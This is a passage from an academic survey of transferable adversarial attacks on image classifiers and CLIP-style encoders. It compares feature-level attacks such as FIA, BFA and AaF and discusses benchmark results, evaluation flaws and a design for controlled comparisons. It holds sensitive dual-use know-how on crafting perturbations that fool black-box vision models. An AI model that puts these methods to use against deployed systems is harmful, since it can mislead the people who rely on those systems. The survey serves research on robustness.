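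*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally go with better transfer. It also uses a starting attack, but takes the feature changes from many of that attack's steps and fits a linear model that predicts the classification loss from them. It then pushes the features in the direction given by the fitted weights, so the classification loss determines how much each feature counts.

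### FIA: weighting the features by importance

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) of Wang, Guo and colleagues needs no starting attack. It measures how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's logit for the true class and tries to weaken the features that contribute most. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the clean image and set a random selection of pixels to zero in each.
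2. On each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit z_y with respect to the features at layer k.
3. Add up the gradients and scale the total to length 1, which gives a weight w for every feature.
4. Use MI-FGSM to minimise Σ w · f_k(x′), with the weights fixed.

The attack lowers features with positive weights, which support the true class, and raises features with negative weights. Averaging gradients over masked copies is meant to cancel the surrogate's peculiarities. Suppose the gradient on one feature is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three masked copies, and on another it is 1.5, −1.4 and −0.1. The averages are 1 and 0, so the attack concentrates on the first feature, even though the second had the largest single gradient.

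FIA is closely related to the untargeted logit loss, which minimises z_y. Without masks, the weights are the derivatives of z_y with respect to the features at the clean image, up to a positive factor. By the chain rule, the first gradient on the pixels is then

Σ (∂z_y/∂f_k) · ∇ₓf_k = ∇ₓz_y

Unmasked FIA and the logit loss therefore take the same first step. Their later steps differ because the logit loss recomputes the weights each time, while FIA keeps the original ones. FIA thus modifies the logit loss by averaging over masked copies and freezing the weights.

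Wang, Guo and colleagues compared FIA with two feature losses that ignore the true label. NRDM maximises the distance ‖f_k(x′) − f_k(x)‖₂. FDA lowers activations that are above the average across channels and raises those below it, on the assumption that strong activations support the correct label. The table averages the success rates in percent over the six victims that differ from each surrogate, and the last column averages all 24 pairs:

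| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with cross-entropy | 36.7 | 46.6 | 64.6 | 84.4 | 58.1 |
| The same with DI | 49.2 | 57.3 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 69.6 |
| NRDM | 43.9 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| FDA | 32.7 | 53.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 57.7 |
| FIA | 74.0 | 73.7 | 87.3 | 96.0 | 82.8 |

Attacking the features instead of the output improved transfer little by itself. NRDM beat MI-FGSM by 3 points on average and FDA was slightly worse, and with VGG-16 as the surrogate both did worse than MI-FGSM on every victim. FIA beat MI-FGSM in all 24 pairs, by an average of 25 points, so its weights seem to matter much more than the layer. The table doesn't show whether the weights help because of the class information or the masks. Random masking resembles the random resizing in DI, so an output loss might get part of the same benefit,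 but FIA still outperformed cross-entropy with DI by 13 points.

### BFA and the 2026 benchmark

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the black-box feature-driven attack (BFA). Like FIA, BFA attacks a weighted feature map, but it computes the weights from a different set of images. According to Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, BFA runs an iterative gradient attack on the surrogate and computes the weights from the intermediate images. This is meant to downplay white-box features, which are specific to the surrogate, and strengthen black-box features, which other models are more likely to use. BFA also changes FIA's loss to distinguish between positive and negative contributions.

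This may work because the first few steps of an ordinary attack suppress the features that are easiest to disturb on the surrogate. Gradients on the partly altered images then show which features still support the true class, and other models may also rely on these. If so, the initial attack provides a starting point and also helps separate the surrogate's own features from shared ones.

The benchmark tests these attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Two other entries are included here for comparison. RPA computes FIA's weights with masks that cover patches of various sizes instead of single pixels. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the features directly, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixels that reproduce the perturbed features. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. The "recomputed" columns average the benchmark's individual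 results, both including and excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Published average | Recomputed, all 13 models | Recomputed, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with cross-entropy | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
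| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 |

ILA and FIA are close to MI-FGSM overall, by either the published or the recomputed average. Both do better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 but slightly worse on the vision transformer, ViT. For several attacks, the published average doesn't match the thirteen results it is supposed to summarise. ILA is slightly below MI-FGSM by the published average and slightly above it by the recomputed one.

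BFA succeeds on unseen models about twice as often as MI-FGSM. It gains at least 36 points on every undefended victim, including ViT, where it succeeds 52.7% of the time compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. On the five defended models, its gain ranges from 4 points on the adversarially trained model to 60 points on the HGD defence. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* scores below MI-FGSM, while ILPD averages about 63%. The choice of layer doesn't explain such differences between attacks on intermediate features. The clearest case is RPA, which scores about 20 points higher than FIA with the same basic design but different masks for determining the weights.

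Changing the output loss made much less difference in the same benchmark. The temperature-based attack from *Fuzziness-tuned* averaged 36.5%, slightly less than MI-FGSM with ordinary cross-entropy. The best feature losses scored clearly higher than both. But BFA scored lower than several attacks that keep cross-entropy and transform the input, so good transfer doesn't require a feature loss.

FIA improved success far less in the benchmark than in its own paper. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Wang, Guo and colleagues raised success on Inception-v3 from 57.2% with MI-FGSM to 85.3% with FIA. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA raised it from 37.4% to 40.2%. The benchmark also uses smaller images, and a layer that suits one network may not suit another. A large published gain for a feature loss may therefore depend on settings that the attacker would have to find again for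 each surrogate.

### Pushing features towards a chosen class

A targeted attack must make the victim model detect features of the target class, not just damage those of the true class. An attacker can try to do this by matching the features of one photograph of the target class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes an earlier attack of this kind as effective for targeted transfer but notes low success on ImageNet.

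The feature-distribution attack targets a whole class instead of a single photograph. The attacker trains a small auxiliary classifier on the surrogate's features at layer k to estimate the probability g_t(f_k(x)) that they come from an image of class t, then changes the pixels to raise this probability. Training the auxiliary classifier requires class labels, so the attack still depends on a classification task, though at an earlier layer.

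*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) extends the method to several layers. It reports that feature attacks were much stronger than output-layer attacks in all three situations it tested. But this comparison doesn't show whether feature losses beat the best output losses, because it came before Zhao and colleagues showed how much the logit loss and longer runs improve output attacks. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of target class and layer needs its own auxiliary classifier.

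### Does the starting loss still matter after fine-tuning?

A cheaper approach is to run an ordinary targeted attack and then spend a few steps adjusting its result in feature space. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared three ways of doing this. One is a targeted version of ILA. Another, feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), computes two sets of FIA-style weights. The weights w_t measure how much each feature of the attacked image x′ supports the target, and w_y measure how much each feature of the clean image x supports the true class. FFT then maximises

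Σ (w_t − β · w_y) · f_k(x″)

with β = 0.2, which strengthens the target's features and, less forcefully, suppresses those of the true class. Their own method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), masks patches instead of pixels when it computes the weights and smooths the result. It also returns a weighted average of the images from successive steps, in which each earlier image counts 0.8 times as much as the next. They found that FFT's images tend to oscillate around the edge of a flat region of the loss surface, and averaging moves the result towards its centre.

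Fine-tuning ran for ten steps after 160 steps of the starting attack, while the attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, AaF raised targeted success from 11.3% to 50.3% when the starting attack used cross-entropy, and from 37.1% to 53.2% when it used the logit loss. The gap between the two losses shrank from 26 percentage points to 3.

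That is one of the more favourable pairs for cross-entropy. The next table averages success rates over all twelve surrogate-victim pairs among ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. "Margin" is the loss from *Logit Margin Matters*, and SupHigh is a loss that also suppresses the other labels to which the surrogate gives high confidence.

| Starting loss | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
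|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| Logit loss | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| Margin | 21.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| SupHigh | 23.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.2 |

The starting loss still matters after fine-tuning with AaF, but about half as much. The logit loss leads cross-entropy by 11.8 points without fine-tuning and by 5.8 points after AaF, and stays ahead in all twelve pairs. On average, cross-entropy with AaF beats the logit loss without fine-tuning. The other three starting losses are within 2 points of one another after AaF.

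FFT and AaF may help cross-entropy so much because they compute w_t from the gradient of the target's logit, whichever loss produced the starting image. Fine-tuning a cross-entropy example therefore partly replaces cross-entropy with something close to the logit loss. ILA instead keeps the direction of the starting attack, and it narrows the gap least, to 9.4 points. The comparison isn't controlled, because AaF also adds smoothing and averaging, which could help a weak start more than a strong one.

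Ten steps of fine-tuning with AaF don't always make up for a weaker starting loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, AaF raised success from 0.3% to 5.9% for cross-entropy and from 10.2% to 16.9% for the logit loss, so the gap grew slightly. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, AaF raised cross-entropy from 59.0% to 72.3%, but the logit loss reached 78.6% without fine-tuning and gained less than a point from it.

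### Surrogates without classes

Some surrogates, such as image encoders, have no class scores to attack. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other systems use for tasks such as search or captioning. CLIP, a widely used model, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

Attacks on such models can optimise similarity between embeddings instead of a classification loss. For an encoder E, an untargeted attack minimises the similarity between the altered image and the original, and a targeted attack maximises the similarity between the altered image and an image x_t with the desired content:

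untargeted: minimise cos( E(x + δ), E(x) )

targeted: maximise cos( E(x + δ), E(x_t) )

The targeted objective has the same form as the angle loss for classifiers. The angle loss turns the surrogate's features towards the last layer's weights for the target class, while the targeted objective turns them towards E(x_t), the embedding of an example. The embedding of a caption can replace E(x_t).

The attack loss is even less closely tied to the attack goal for an encoder than for a classifier. An encoder outputs an embedding instead of a label, so the attack's success depends on what a later system does with that embedding. A drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 might change a caption completely or not at all.

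*X-TransferBench*, a collection of perturbations released with a 2025 paper on attacks against CLIP, provides evidence that attacks on encoders can transfer widely. Each perturbation is universal, meaning that the attacker can add it unchanged to any image. The developers claim that these perturbations transfer across datasets, model architectures and tasks. Their claim is about the finished perturbations and doesn't compare feature similarity with other objectives.

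An attacker can still get class scores from CLIP by writing a caption for each class and using the image's similarity to each caption as that class's logit. The attacker can then use cross-entropy, the CW loss or the logit loss, but the result depends on the choice of classes and captions.

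## How much of a reported gain comes from the loss itself?

An attacker can change more than the loss. Wang and colleagues tested many of the other choices in their benchmark, mostly with cross-entropy as the loss. The table gives average untargeted success rates in percent for attacks crafted on ResNet-50. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, while the last column covers only the other twelve models.

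| Change to the attack | Method | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| Momentum | MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Best gradient method | MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Best input transformation | OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Best modified surrogate | DRA | 86.4 | 85.8 |

MEF looks for perturbations that keep the loss high even when they shift slightly. OPS adds up gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients better reflect what images of each class look like. All three more than double MI-FGSM's average, but the temperature-based change to the output loss described earlier did slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

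### Why the gains do not add up

Compared with MI-FGSM, MEF raises the success rate by 39 points, OPS by 53 and DRA by 48. Much of the gain must overlap, because adding all three to MI-FGSM's own success rate would give 178%.

The benchmark's categories don't isolate the effect of the loss. VA-I-FGSM, which the benchmark lists as a gradient method, adds gradients computed for other labels, which changes the weights on the logits much as a new loss would. It also takes larger steps. The benchmark lists TRAP as a new objective, but TRAP also randomly transforms the image at each step.

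The RCE paper's results allow a cleaner calculation, because it tested two losses both with and without MI, DI and TI. These are its success rates from ResNet-50:

| Attack | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | Targeted, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.8 | 0.5 |
| RCE | 36.8 | 3.9 |
| Cross-entropy with MI, DI and TI | 82.4 | 38.2 |
| RCE with MI, DI and TI | 83.0 | 70.2 |

In the untargeted attack, RCE adds 2.0 points without the three techniques and 0.6 points with them, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the techniques. In the targeted attack, RCE adds 3.4 points without the techniques and 32.0 with them. The techniques alone add 37.7 points. Using both adds 69.7 points, which is 28.6 more than the sum of their separate gains, so there is no single correct figure for the loss's share.

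Gains are also hard to attribute when a method keeps the usual loss. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) report a 26.2% gain in success rate on ImageNet, over ten victims and 16 existing attacks. They attribute it to a learned starting perturbation and to small, temporary changes in the surrogate's weights. However, their method chooses the starting perturbation using feedback from a second model, Inception-v3. Attacks that used only ResNet-50 had less information, and two of the ten victims are hardened versions of Inception-v3. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra model.

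### What a success rate counts

Including the surrogate, ResNet-50, raises every attack's average success rate, and it raises the averages of weak attacks most. MI-FGSM's success rate is 1.4 times that of I-FGSM in the published averages and 1.5 times when ResNet-50 is excluded. Some attacks, such as MTA, take gradients from a newly trained surrogate instead of ResNet-50. MTA fools ResNet-50 on 68.7% of images, while SGM, which attacks it directly, fools it on 100%. MTA therefore leads SGM by about 3 points on the other twelve models but by only 0.5 points in the published averages.

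Success rates also include the victim's errors on clean images. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for two hardened models on which PGD, the baseline attack, had no measurable effect. The first, which was adversarially trained, labels 77.8% of clean images correctly, so its error rate without an attack is 22.2%. PGD's success rate on it is 22.1%. On the second model, the clean error rate and PGD's success rate are both 18.6%.

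Subtracting the clean error rate helps, but it can hide some successes. Suppose a victim mislabels 400 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack causes errors on 30 of the other 600 but accidentally corrects 20 of the 400. The usual success rate is 41%, and subtracting the clean error rate leaves one point. The best measure of what the attack can do is its success rate on the images that the victim originally labelled correctly, which is 5%.

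*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the error rate without an attack above its results. This rate averages 12.3% on the paper's defended CIFAR-10 models. The attack VNI-FGSM, using an undefended surrogate, raises it by only 3.4 points, to 15.7%.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, counting a transfer only if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the altered one. This excludes images that either model mislabelled before they were altered, but it also discards examples that fool the victim without fooling the surrogate. That would slightly disadvantage a loss such as RCE in targeted attacks, where it fooled the surrogate less often than cross-entropy did but transferred better.

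An average also depends on which victims it includes. Zhao and colleagues tested PGD and CDA, which trains a network to produce perturbations. Against Inception-v3, CDA succeeded on 97.8% of images and PGD on 43.6%. Against NRP, a defence that tries to clean the image first, CDA succeeded on 3.9% and PGD on 78.9%. Including more defences like NRP would raise PGD's average relative to CDA's. Even these figures depend on the set-up, since Wang and colleagues report 70.8% for CDA against NRP.

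### New methods that lose to older ones

In the benchmark, several methods transfer worse than older ones with the same budget, step size and number of steps. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 attack that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averages 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient methods listed after it score lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Among input transformations, seven of the 15 methods listed after DEM score below its 68.1%.

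Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which papers proposing a new method leave out strong baselines. For example, some papers that introduced input transformations compared them with gradient methods, which are generally weaker.

But the benchmark does not give each attack the same amount of computation. VMI-FGSM averages gradients over many nearby points at each step, whereas AI-FGTM computes only one gradient. Given the same number of gradient computations, AI-FGTM could run many more steps, which might shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack uses.

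The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues shows that the number of copies can strongly affect a comparison. Papers on newer input transformations often averaged gradients over several altered copies of the image but compared the result with DI or TI using one copy. When every method used the same number of copies, DI, the oldest of the five, always transferred best, and Admix, the newest, transferred poorly. With five copies each, attacks from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 on 69.8% of images with DI and 53.4% with Admix. In the benchmark, DI reached only 57.1% and Admix 67.7%. The two tests also differ in momentum and the number of steps, so the copies may not explain the whole reversal.

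Zhao and colleagues also criticise papers that compare a new method A plus an old method B with B alone, instead of comparing A directly with B. The Admix paper, for instance, compared Admix plus SI, another transformation, with SI alone. This test shows that Admix adds something to SI, but SI might add just as much to Admix. The same problem arises when a paper tests a loss only together with a new transformation.

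Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps. In their tests, the success of momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and sometimes then fell, while most other attacks needed more steps. Any fixed number of steps therefore favours some methods over others. The targeted attacks with 20 and 300 steps showed that this also applies to losses.

### Perturbations with the same budget can look different

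Attacks with the same budget can change different numbers of pixel values by the maximum amount, so Zhao and colleagues measured how visible each attack's perturbations are. Their measures include PSNR, which falls as the average squared change grows; LPIPS, which uses a network's features to estimate how different two images look; and FID, which compares the set of altered images with the set of originals. The table gives results for five of their attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Less visible perturbations have a higher PSNR and a lower LPIPS and FID.

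| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 (%) | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 28.1 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI | 69.8 | 28.0 | 0.176 | 66 |
| MI | 55.8 | 24.9 | 0.290 | 48 |
| FIA | 88.4 | 26.5 | 0.225 | 140 |
| CDA | 97.8 | 24.2 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

DI gains 26 points over PGD with almost no change in PSNR or LPIPS. Momentum (MI) gains 12 points but makes the perturbation much stronger. The PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel change of about 10 levels with PGD and 14.6 with MI, so some of MI's gain may come from using more of the perturbation budget. FIA, which uses a feature loss, also produces more visible perturbations than PGD on all three measures.

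Output losses could differ in the same way, because a loss whose gradient keeps changing direction may leave many pixel changes below the limit. Since longer perturbations transferred better to commercial services, a comparison of losses should report the length of the perturbations as well as the per-pixel limit.

Visible changes to an image are one sign of an attack, but there are others. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced a perturbation. The network identified CDA every time, but PGD only 18% of the time. CDA also made the victim model label almost every image "harp", a pattern that a system's operator could easily notice.

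### How the surrogate's training changes transfer

The same architecture can be a good or a bad surrogate depending on its training. Zhang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD and varied only the surrogate's training. The table gives success rates in percent on ResNet-50, averaged over three random seeds.

| Surrogate's training | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
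|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3 | 92.8 | 18.3 |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 13.5 | 29.4 | 2.0 |
| Label smoothing, weakest setting | 33.4 | 59.9 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 99.8 | 35.0 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 83.1 | 99.9 | 44.2 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Label smoothing gives every wrong class a small share of the label. SAM trains for weights that still work well when they are changed slightly, and Jacobian regularisation penalises logits that are highly sensitive to the pixels. With the smaller budget, untargeted success ranges from 13.5% to 83.1%, a far wider range than any change of output loss produced in the untargeted tests.

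Zhang and colleagues explain these results with two of the factors described earlier, the curvature of the surrogate's loss surface and the similarity between the surrogate's gradients and the victim's. Adversarial training with a small budget flattens the surface considerably and reduces gradient similarity only slightly, so transfer improves. A larger budget hardly flattens the surface any further but keeps reducing similarity, so transfer declines. Label smoothing also flattens the surface, but it reduces similarity so much that transfer gets worse.

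No single training method was best everywhere. SAM beat Jacobian regularisation in most tests on CIFAR-10 but lost to it in all 24 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The results also varied with the random seed. For standard surrogates on CIFAR-10, the error bars were often 2 to 5 points, and for some regularised surrogates they exceeded 15. Differences of one or two points between losses on a single surrogate could easily disappear if the same network were trained with another seed.

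A surrogate's accuracy and robustness predict transfer poorly. One modified ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues tested labelled only 34.9% of clean images correctly, yet perturbations made with it fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used each one to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks tested, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor. But with only ten surrogates, chance alone produces a correlation outside that range about one time in seven, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

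Whether the surrogate is defended at all matters more. Fenaux and colleagues found that VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 victims by 3.4 points with undefended surrogates and by 17.2 points with a moderately robust one. Against undefended victims, the increases were 79.6 and 23.8 points, so averaging over both kinds of victim would hide that the better surrogate depends on the victim.

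Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy by default, and Fenaux and colleagues compared complete attacks. Neither group ranked losses across its surrogates. Some evidence comes from the targeted tests described earlier, where RCE and the logit loss still beat cross-entropy when the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Those tests did not cover label smoothing, CutMix or SAM.

There is reason to expect the ranking of losses to change when the surrogate is trained with label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same share of the label. If the surrogate reproduced its smoothed labels exactly, all wrong classes would have equal probabilities. Cross-entropy would then raise them all equally, as RCE does, so the attack's first step would be the same with either loss. The first steps would differ on a surrogate that gives one wrong class a much higher probability than the others.

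Wang and colleagues note that the standard software library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and they recommend using them. Two existing papers that both report results for "ResNet-50" may therefore have used quite different surrogates. If Wang and colleagues used the new weights in their own benchmark, that could be one reason the logit loss had unexpectedly low success on the surrogate there.

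### A comparison that would isolate the loss

A controlled test would change only the loss. Each loss would attack the same images on the same surrogate weights, with the same budget, update rule and momentum. If the attack uses random transformations, each loss should get the same random draws at each step. Each loss should also get the same total number of gradient computations, so that a loss that needs several per step gets fewer steps. The tester should save the results as ordinary image files before testing them on a victim model, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because an attacker usually has to deliver a file with whole-number pixel values.

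Some settings need separate tuning for each loss because their best values depend on it. They include the step size, the number of steps, the temperature, the CW loss's κ and the layer for a feature loss. Every loss, including cross-entropy, should get the same number of tuning trials. The tester should tune on separate images and models, never on the victim models.

The test should use surrogates from at least two architectures. It should train each architecture with standard training, label smoothing, SAM and adversarial training with a small budget, using several random seeds for each method. It should also run every loss with and without input transformations, because the loss's effect can depend on them as strongly as it did in the targeted RCE results.

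The victims should exclude the surrogate. The tester should report results separately for undefended convolutional networks, transformers and defended models, and include the error rate without an attack for each. Untargeted success should count only images that the victim labels correctly before the attack. Targeted tests should leave out images that the victim already gives the target label. Each result should include the perturbation's average Euclidean length and a measure of perceptual difference such as LPIPS. If one loss produces longer perturbations, the tester can lower the perturbation budget for that loss until the lengths match, then check whether its advantage remains.

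Because every loss attacks the same images, the uncertainty should come from paired results. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 60 fool the victim only with loss A and 40 only with loss B. A leads by 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is about

√(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 1 point

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. If the two success rates were near 75% and came from different images, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and a lead of 2 points would mean little.

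This interval covers only the choice of images. To account for variation from the surrogate's random seed, the tester should calculate A's lead for each seed and report how much it varies. If A leads by 5 points on one copy of ResNet-50 and trails by 3 on another, attacking more images won't show which loss is better.
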